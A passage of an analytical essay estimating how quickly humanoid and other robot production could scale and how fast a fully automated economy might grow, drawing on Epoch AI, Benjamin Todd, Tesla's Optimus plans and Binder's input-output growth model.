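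Workers would have to accept being filmed and corrected all day. Only 9% of the American plants in the 2021 survey named employee attitudes as a barrier to AI, while 43% named cost. But probably few of those plants were using AI to watch individual workers, and resistance could grow once they did.

The software could reach millions of phones within weeks, and the Indian plants improved within a year. Moving people between jobs and reorganising old factories would take longer, so most of the gain would probably arrive over two to five years. A threefold gain over three years would mean growth of about 44% a year, far faster than any large economy has ever grown. Growth from this source would then stop. If robots later doubled output every year, starting from a threefold gain instead of a tenfold one would delay reaching any given level of output by less than two years.

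## How fast robots could be manufactured

Growth beyond what AI-directed workers could deliver would require factories to build machines that do the physical work. If software that could control a robot in most manual jobs arrived in the next year or two, it could be copied quickly, but few suitable robots existed at the end of 2026.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), by the Epoch AI researchers who wrote the earlier survey of robot control, gives the most detailed estimate of how quickly robot production could grow. Denain and Rivière look at how fast production grew in past emergencies, then work out which factories and parts would be in short supply.

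### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time is the least reliable of these figures. If it held until 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids a year, but production is much easier to grow from a few hundred robots than from half a million. In addition, most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

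Even so, humanoid output grew almost as fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's starting figure. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count of more than 16,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

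Other firms' counts differ a lot, perhaps because they disagree about whether a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

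Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing and warehousing received 13% and 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

The market for industrial arms is much bigger but is growing more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). China installed 354,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was nearly 60,000 more than its previous record and accounted for almost all of the world's growth. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that carry goods around warehouses, rose 24% to almost 250,000, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

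### How fast production grew in wartime

Denain and Rivière assume that robots able to do most manual work would cause a demand shock, a sudden jump in orders large enough that money stops being a constraint. They looked for past emergencies that caused similar shocks in demand for other complex goods. The table shows how many times larger each year's output was than the last, before and after the shock. The final column divides the figure after the shock by the figure before it.

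| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

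They treat speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 as the best guide for robots. For mature products such as arms, this would shorten the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months. If manufacturers were making about 700,000 arms a year when the shock came, they could be making 3 to 9 million a year three years later.

Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million that they report. The top of the range looks too high, because no case in the table grew 5.5-fold a year. At the pace of synthetic rubber, the fastest case, output would reach about 20 million a year.

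Wartime production may overstate or understate how fast robots could be manufactured. Governments could order car plants to make tanks, and no government has comparable power over robot makers in peacetime. But a machine that could replace a large share of manual labour would be worth far more to investors than any product in the table.

### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, while most Western countries would need two years or more. In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new factory. Ford retooled its Louisville plant for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

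One estimate of the floor space robots need is based on RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid factory. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year, though it makes 150 to 500. If Agility reached 60% of its target, each square foot would produce about 0.09 humanoids a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car plants produce. Making 10 million humanoids a year would therefore take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 workers to build them.

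A newer factory gives a similar figure. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant of about 14,000 square metres (150,000 square feet) in Liuzhou. The company plans to make more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year there, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is about 0.07 robots per square foot per year. UBTECH also says the line can finish a robot every ten minutes, which would be more than 50,000 a year if it never stopped. The planned output therefore implies that the line will run only about a fifth of the time or take a long time to reach full speed. So far the ten-minute pace is based on a simulation and very little actual production.

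American output is smaller. Figure said in April 2026 that its plant had gone from building one humanoid robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days (The Robot Beat, 2026). Just over 80% of the robots passed their final inspection the first time.

### Precision reducers and the limit of 500,000 humanoids

A robot's electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox between the motor and the joint that reduces speed and increases turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The gears have to fit together with almost no play, because any looseness at the joint allows more movement farther along the limb. On an arm 60 cm long, a tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder lets the hand move by about a millimetre.

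A humanoid has 20 to 40 of these gearboxes. Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each part by the number one robot needs, and so calculated the maximum number of humanoids that existing supply could support.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers (wrists and other tight spaces) | 1,000,000 |
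| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws (which turn rotation into a strong push) | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | About 4,500,000 |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid robot needs 6, so current production is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. The 2 million cycloidal reducers made each year, at 4 per robot, are enough for the same number. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but at 2026's pace of growth, output would reach it in about two years. Current production of cameras, batteries and wiring is enough for far more robots.

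Existing supply would support fewer than 500,000 robots, because makers of industrial arms and other machines need the same gearboxes. Better hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 powered joints in its body and another 50 in its newest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each hand joint needed its own gearbox, a robot would use nearly three times as many as its body alone requires. But Denain and Rivière argue that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not need such hands, and that good software has often made up for simple grippers.

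All of these limits are rough estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that demand for robot parts is nearly impossible to estimate because robot makers have no standard list of parts.

Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres needed for chips, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with a shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

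McKinsey is less optimistic about strain-wave reducers, because each new line needs special tooling and measuring equipment and customers take a long time to approve the product. It thinks roller screws could be an even tighter bottleneck, since few firms make them and they have few substitutes. Suppliers also will not build large plants for a product that sells in small numbers. A surge in demand would remove that obstacle immediately, but suppliers would still have to install the machines and prove that the gears last.

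### Magnets and China's share of supply

Compact, powerful motors also need rare-earth magnets. China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the world's capacity to refine the metals and process the magnets, according to McKinsey. Elon Musk told investors in 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets had limited production of Optimus, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*.

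Export controls mainly hurt manufacturers outside China, and Chinese companies shipped 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. A very fast increase in robot production would therefore probably start in China, and other countries would have to buy Chinese parts or spend years building their own supply.

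### Epoch's range for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts into a range for the annual rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 20 million | Not estimated |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

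The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full production. Making more than 15 million humanoids would require reducer makers to expand unusually fast and would probably require robot makers to settle for simple hands.

The range assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run everything. It leaves out robots that build robots and advanced AI directing the expansion, both of which could raise the figures. The range also assumes the demand shock, which requires robots to work much better than they do now. Forecasts without a shock are far lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, counting only robots that makers sell to others, according to an article on the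 Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

Even 10 million robots a year would add only modestly to the world's labour. If each robot matched a person's speed and ran day and night, it might do the work of two or three people. A year's production would then equal about 25 million workers, or around 1% of the people who do physical jobs. These robots would change little in the first few years if they were spread across the world economy, but they could matter much sooner if they were concentrated in the industries that make robots and their parts.

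### A billion robots a year from car factories

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reaches a much larger number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by starting from the weight of the world's cars. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If half of that capacity could switch to humanoid robots weighing about 80 kg each, it would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, as it did when carmakers switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War, but that it could take much longer.

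He argues that demand would be enormous because robots would become much cheaper. He assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 when makers produce 10,000 a year. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots followed the same curve, ten doublings would multiply output by about 1,000 and cost by 0.8^10, or 0.107, so a robot would cost about $11,000.

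The result depends heavily on how much the cost falls with each doubling of output, which ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries. At 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost about $600. Experience curves track cumulative rather than annual output, but the two grow at a similar rate when production grows steadily. Todd's starting price is reasonable, since McKinsey puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000.

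He also argues that a humanoid uses about a tenth of the material in a car, so the cost could eventually fall to around $1,000, or $2,000 if delicate parts stay expensive. The 20% curve implies a similar cost, about $2,500 at a billion robots a year.

A $10,000 robot that runs continuously for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add about 3 cents. Todd thinks the computing to run the AI might cost $10 an hour at first but expects this cost to become negligible within about six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, far below wages in rich countries.

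### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's best plausible case for 2030 is about a hundredth of Todd's figure, partly because Epoch's estimate covers three years after the shock and Todd's covers five. If humanoid output reached 10 million a year and then grew 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold annually for two years, it would reach 120 to 300 million a year.

Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how they convert car production into robot production. Todd converts by weight, so a plant could make about nine robots for each car it makes now. Denain and Rivière convert by floor space, and by their figures a square foot of factory makes about as many robots as cars. At that rate, all the world's car plants would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. Neither method is clearly right. Robots are smaller than cars, so a mature plant might pack them in more densely than RoboFab, but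 they have many small joints that need careful assembly and testing.

A robot's weight is a better guide to the metal it needs than to the parts it needs. Making a billion humanoids a year with 22 reducers each would take 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times what the world makes now, and car plants do not make them. A reader of Todd's post similarly objected that the usual bottleneck is the flow of parts from layers of suppliers rather than the final factory, and that precise multi-jointed machines are still largely hand-built. The reader thought the move to mass production would take 20 years. Todd says that if car factories could not convert, doubling output every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years to reach a billion.

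Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, while Epoch excludes such help. AI could help early by designing robots that need fewer precision gears and by finding faults on new production lines. Robots that assemble other robots would probably matter less at first, because assembly needs few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. Scaling up RoboFab's staffing plan without economies of scale gives nearly 800,000. Governments and companies could recruit either number of workers, so the larger gain would come from robots working in the plants that make gears and other parts.

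### Tesla's conversion of Fremont

Tesla is now testing Todd's idea in the old NUMMI plant at Fremont. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the company had removed its Model S and Model X lines and was installing the first Optimus lines. Production began by October, which fits Epoch's estimate of 6 to 10 months for converting a car plant in the United States.

Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year. In the year to March 2026, it made about 50,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, including some built in Texas. If the line reaches its planned rate, Tesla will make at least 20 robots for every car it made in the same space, more than Todd assumed. But the old car lines were probably running well below capacity, which inflates this ratio.

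Reaching that rate will be much harder than installing the equipment. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said in October it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, because the design is still changing. The hands are the hardest part, Tesla does not yet trust its custom gears to last, and Musk wants to be sure the robots will not wear out after a month. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so output depends on whichever part is slowest to arrive. Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it has made.

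On Tesla's July earnings call, Musk told investors, "With Optimus, there is no supply chain", according to a transcript. An electric car could use wheels, windscreens and mirrors from existing suppliers, but Tesla has had to develop suppliers for the robot's parts or make them itself. This is the main weakness in Todd's comparison with wartime, when carmakers already had suppliers for much of what a tank needed.

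Tesla's forecasts also have a poor record. In January 2025 Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he admitted that none was doing useful work, according to Electrek. He now expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, and Tesla plans to use its first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data. Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas that it hopes will eventually make 10 million a year, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). That equals the upper end of Epoch's plausible range for the whole world in 2030.

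## How fast an automated economy could grow

Epoch's range for robot production in 2030 assumes that people build and run the factories. If machines did all of that work, growth would be limited by how long the economy takes to duplicate its machines, buildings and robots. Forethought and Binder estimate that time at about a year.

### Why growth changes if workers can be manufactured

Countries today reinvest little of their output because extra factories need extra workers. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would make it worth reinvesting far more by supplying the labor.

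Suppose each dollar of equipment produces 60 cents' worth of goods a year, with no need for extra workers, and loses 10 cents of its value to wear. If the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, it adds 12 cents of new equipment per dollar and loses 10, so it grows by 2% a year. If it reinvests everything, it adds 60 cents and loses 10, so it grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months, even though the equipment is no more productive.

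The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from models of economic growth. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

### Two rough estimates

In an appendix to the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the capital in US factories by the value those factories add to their materials each year. They give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added for 2022, but both figures should be in trillions. US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) data put capital at $5.46 trillion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, and value added at $2.68 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024). The error does not affect the ratio, so US factories take about two years to add as much value as their capital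 is worth. If they continuously reinvested all the value they add, their capital would double in about 1.4 years, ignoring depreciation.

Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to "1 year or less" by assuming that AI control would make factories two to four times as productive. That is a guess, far above the 17% gain in the Indian management trial. They also expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of robots. However, BEA's capital figure includes software and research as well as buildings and machines, so the physical equipment pays for itself somewhat faster than the ratio suggests.

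Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months.

But a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the factory's owner normally recovers that cost over ten years and now has to recover it in one, that part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost. They put less weight on this method than on the factory ratio, and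 their appendix concludes more loosely that early doublings would take "a few years".

Payback times are also a poor guide to how fast a whole economy could grow. With a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, Binder calculates a payback time of only six weeks. This measures how quickly a buyer recovers the robot's price while other people supply the steel, electricity and buildings. An economy that copies itself has to produce more of those too.

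### The input-output model

Binder's model uses input-output tables to include these suppliers. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of America's steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder published his calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* and revised it in May 2026, using more realistic figures for robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates.

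The model has 398 industries. Their yearly outputs form a list, x, and three matrices describe what each industry needs.

- **A, inputs:** the dollars of each good that an industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- **B, capital:** the dollars of each kind of equipment and building that it must have installed to make a dollar of output a year.
- **D, depreciation:** the dollars of each good that it needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per dollar of output.

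If the economy consumes nothing, trades with nobody and grows at a rate g, its output has exactly three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what industries use up, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Binder solves for the largest g that satisfies the equation when every industry grows at the same rate. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

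In any mix of industries, the good that is scarcest relative to the economy's current needs limits how fast everything can grow together. Moving capacity into the industry that makes it raises that limit until another good becomes the scarcest. Once all goods are equally scarce, any further change to the mix would create a new shortage. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one mix has this property, provided that every industry in it depends on all the others, directly or through suppliers. Goods that no producer needs, such as restaurant meals, drop out of the mix.

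### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy has only a machine industry and a materials industry. Materials are used to make machines, more materials, and buildings. Each industry needs the following for every dollar of annual output.

| Need | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines installed | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Buildings installed | $0.25 | $0.25 |

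Machines and buildings lose 10% of their value each year. If the machine and materials industries each produce $100 a year, they need $125 of machines, of which $12.50 wears out annually. Replacing those leaves $87.50 of new machines, which expands the stock at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year. Of the $100 of materials, the two industries use up $60, and repairs to their $50 of buildings take $5. The remaining $35 expands the stock of buildings at the same rate, so the economy doubles about once a year.

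| Yearly output | Growth the machines allow | Growth the buildings allow | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 machines, $100 materials | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| $120 machines, $80 materials | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $80 machines, $120 materials | 0.52 | 1.18 | 0.52 |

This economy slows down if it makes more machines, because it runs short of buildings to put them in, or if it makes more materials, because it runs short of machines.

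### Results with today's production methods

Binder first assumes that labour is free, to show how fast the equipment alone could multiply. At the rate American industry now uses its equipment, the economy would grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

He then adds the cost of replacing workers. Each industry buys robot bodies and rents computing from data centres. A $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work day and night. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers, based on an estimate that one thousand trillion operations a second would match a human brain. At wages of $70,000 a year, replacing a dollar of yearly pay takes about 10 cents' worth of robots and 5 cents' worth of computing equipment. These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

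The table shows results for four levels of machine use. The "adjusted" rates include construction delays and the higher cost of depleted mines and of replacing fossil fuels.

| Machine use | Free labour | Robots and computing included | Ten times those costs | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Full output within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
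| Emergency: round the clock, with normal stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The adjusted rates, which use the normal costs of robots and computing, imply a doubling time of 1.2 years at emergency use and about nine months with no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the two, since robots could change tools quickly but machines would still need to cool. These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything, so any consumption would slow growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that a first doubling from today's industries would take about five years.

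In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips reduces the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. These figures do not support his claim in August that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The true cost could also be outside the range he tested, because the plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans four orders of magnitude. Even then, the problem might not last long, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

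Machine use matters so much because the same equipment produces more when it runs for longer. In the two-industry example, running everything for twice as many hours would raise the rate from 0.70 to 1.50. The rate more than doubles because output doubles while a year's wear stays the same. If wear rose in proportion to use, the rate would be 1.40. Binder uses data in which wear depends on age, and he estimates that making it depend on use would lower his free-labour rates by only 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 with no stops.

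The fastest-growing mix of industries looks very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | Not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | Not listed | 0.5% |

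Robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output. The economy spends far more on the buildings, machine tools and metal that robots would work with, so even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the economy would take longer than that to double.

### Other rich countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Sixteen of them have rates between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France), with an average of 0.54. He excluded the other two, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had suspiciously high rates. Multinational companies report profits in Ireland from production that happens elsewhere, and the UK capital data look faulty.

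The United States scores 0.54 on these tables and 0.61 on the detailed ones, so the coarser data seem to lower the result slightly. The comparison makes it unlikely that the American figure is a quirk of US statistics. It doesn't test the method, because any flaw in the model would affect every country. It also leaves out China, the most likely place for a rapid build-up of robots, because Binder could not find reliable Chinese data. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, since its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

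### Cheaper machines that wear out sooner

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Neither would be true in an automated economy that doubled every year. Binder estimates that changing the methods, using only existing or past technology, would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. At those rates, output would double every four to eight months.

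One change is to build things that cost less and wear out sooner. The yearly cost of owning a building is the value it loses plus the return the same money could have earned elsewhere. A building that lasts 30 years loses about 3% of its price a year, so if the money could earn 5% elsewhere, the building costs about 8% of its price a year to own. A flimsier building that costs 30% less but lasts only ten years costs 10.5% of the durable building's price a year, so the durable one is the better choice.

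In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, money could earn a return of about 80% elsewhere. At that return, the durable building costs 83% of its price a year, and the flimsy one costs only 63% of that same price. Lasting 30 years adds little to a building's value in an economy that doubles annually, because the economy would be about a billion times larger by the thirtieth year.

Binder does not know how far designers could cut the equipment needed for each unit of output, but he considers a 10% cut conservative. His more ambitious limits for each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

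He is more confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as office buildings, drivers' cabs, locker rooms and payroll departments. The table shows his results for emergency machine use, assuming that AI cuts construction times to the fastest on record.

| Change in methods | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Remove what exists only for human workers | 0.88 |
| Also run plants better, build cheaper equipment and use more labour per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 |
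| Remove what exists only for human workers, and use older methods for goods that are easy to compare | 1.12 |
| Use older methods for all comparable goods, run plants better and build cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 |

### Why the 1947 economy scores higher than today's

Binder also calculated the free-labour rate from American tables and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Over that period manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of equipment needed for each tonne of steel. When labour is nearly free, only the equipment matters, so an earlier economy that needed less of it could copy itself faster.

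Suppose an old mill employs 50 people and has $10 million of equipment, while a modern mill with the same output employs five and has $40 million. If wages are $70,000 and equipment costs 10% of its price a year to own, the old mill costs $4.5 million a year to run and the modern one $4.35 million, apart from materials. Binder estimates that machines would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage. The old mill would then cost about $1.3 million a year and the modern one about $4 million. The high returns on capital in a fast-growing economy would make the old mill's advantage larger.

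Binder let his model choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 goods that he could compare across those years. He treated each year's economy as an island that can ship simple goods such as aluminium to the others but has to make its own buildings. The model took heavy industrial goods mostly from the oldest economies and most of the machinery from the 1987 economy.

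The rate reaches 1.12 for goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes of aluminium, which can reasonably be compared across 70 years. The higher figures are less reliable because they compare machines by inflation-adjusted sales value, and a 1987 machine tool may not do everything a 2017 one does. Binder also has not recalculated the cost of depleted resources for these older methods.

Relying on labour-heavy methods makes the result more dependent on capable robots. In the old mill, robots would have to do 50 jobs instead of five, many of them hot, irregular and physical. If robots could do only the simplest work, the modern mill would still be the better choice. I therefore consider rates near 1 much better supported than rates near 2.

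### Acceleration through experience curves

All of these rates stay constant because they are calculated with technology held fixed. Forethought argues that growth would speed up, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry produces more. If machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before cost halves. For the whole economy the figure is about three. It ranges from one to ten for chemicals and from two to ten for energy, but is only 0.2 for computer chips. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

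The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take if the first took a year and growth during each later one stayed at the rate reached when it began.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Cheaper robots alone would do little of this. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free raises the rate at emergency use only from 0.79 to 0.85. Large gains would have to come from construction, machinery and metals, which are much older industries. An industry that has already produced 40 times its current annual output would need almost five years to double that total, even if its output doubled every year, so its costs would fall slowly at first. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital with a poor experience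 curve could hold back the rest.

It is also unclear what makes costs fall. In the past, production and research both grew over time, so the data can't easily separate the effects of production, research and time itself. If costs fall mainly because engineers have had years to solve problems, making more units in one year would reduce costs less, unless AI did the engineering much faster.

Extrapolating experience curves a long way gives absurd results. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot numbers could grow about a billionfold before running short of energy. By that point, the doubling time would be a few days in their cautious case and less than a second in their aggressive case. They prefer a limit of days or weeks, based partly on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which take about six weeks. Experience curves support expecting some acceleration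 over the first few doublings, but they don't reliably predict the final speed.

### Recipes measured in dollars

Binder's tables measure goods in dollars at 2017 prices. An industrial explosion would change prices enormously, but this matters less than it seems to. If the price of materials doubled in the two-industry example, every figure for materials would change, but the economy would still grow at 0.70 because the physical quantities would be the same.

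The main difficulty is that each industry in the model combines many products. A dollar of "machinery" could buy part of a lawnmower or part of a precision grinder, and the model assumes that both need the same inputs. A small product that takes unusually large amounts of equipment or time to make could therefore slow growth without showing up in the tables. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. This reply works for an economy that has already reached the mix of industries that grows fastest, but it is weaker for the early years, when the chip industry would still have to grow.

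### Average plants standing in for new ones

The capital figures describe existing plants, many of them old, and BEA reports the value of their equipment after depreciation. A machine that cost $100 and is halfway through its life may appear as $50, even if it still produces as much as when it was new. An economy that doubles every year has to pay the full $100, because almost all of its machines are new. If new plants needed 50% more capital than the tables show, the rate in the two-industry example would fall from 0.70 to 0.43. How much the tables understate the capital needed depends on how much output machines lose as they age.

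New plants also have problems starting up. In an economy that doubles every year, about half of all capacity is less than a year old. GM's Hamtramck plant was running at half its capacity a year after it opened. If every plant ran at half capacity for its first year, the economy would produce about three-quarters of its capacity. Binder's adjusted rates account for construction time, but they assume plants produce normally as soon as they open.

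Other errors work in the opposite direction. New plants could copy the best existing ones instead of average ones. Some of the depreciation in the tables reflects machines going out of date, which would not happen in a model with fixed technology.

### AI that already works in every industry

The calculation assumes machines can already do every job that production needs, and it doesn't estimate when they might reach that point. It therefore leaves out the weak links that, according to the economists Jones and Tonetti, limit growth even when machines improve rapidly.

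Like 80,000 Hours, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* treats forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation will not happen. The model partly supports this view. Even if errors in the capital data, start-up problems and other omissions cut the adjusted rate of 0.59 by three-quarters, output would still double in under five years, compared with about 35 years in rich economies now. But growth could also be slow because people choose to consume most of what machines make or governments restrict the machines.

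The model is therefore good evidence that existing production methods do not by themselves rule out very fast growth, but it does not estimate how likely such growth is. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

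## Construction time and the conversion of today's economy

A doubling time of about a year assumes an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings, and that puts new plants to work quickly. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and a new factory or power station takes months or years to finish. Binder estimates that these two facts would lengthen the first doubling to four or five years.

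### How waiting slows compounding

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant or machine and its first useful output. Until then, the steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by 2% a year but a lot in one that doubles every year.

Suppose an economy would grow at a rate g if new equipment started work immediately. With a lag of L years, the equipment that starts work today came from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy actually grows at a rate r, it was then exp(−rL) times its present size, so

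r = g × exp(−rL)

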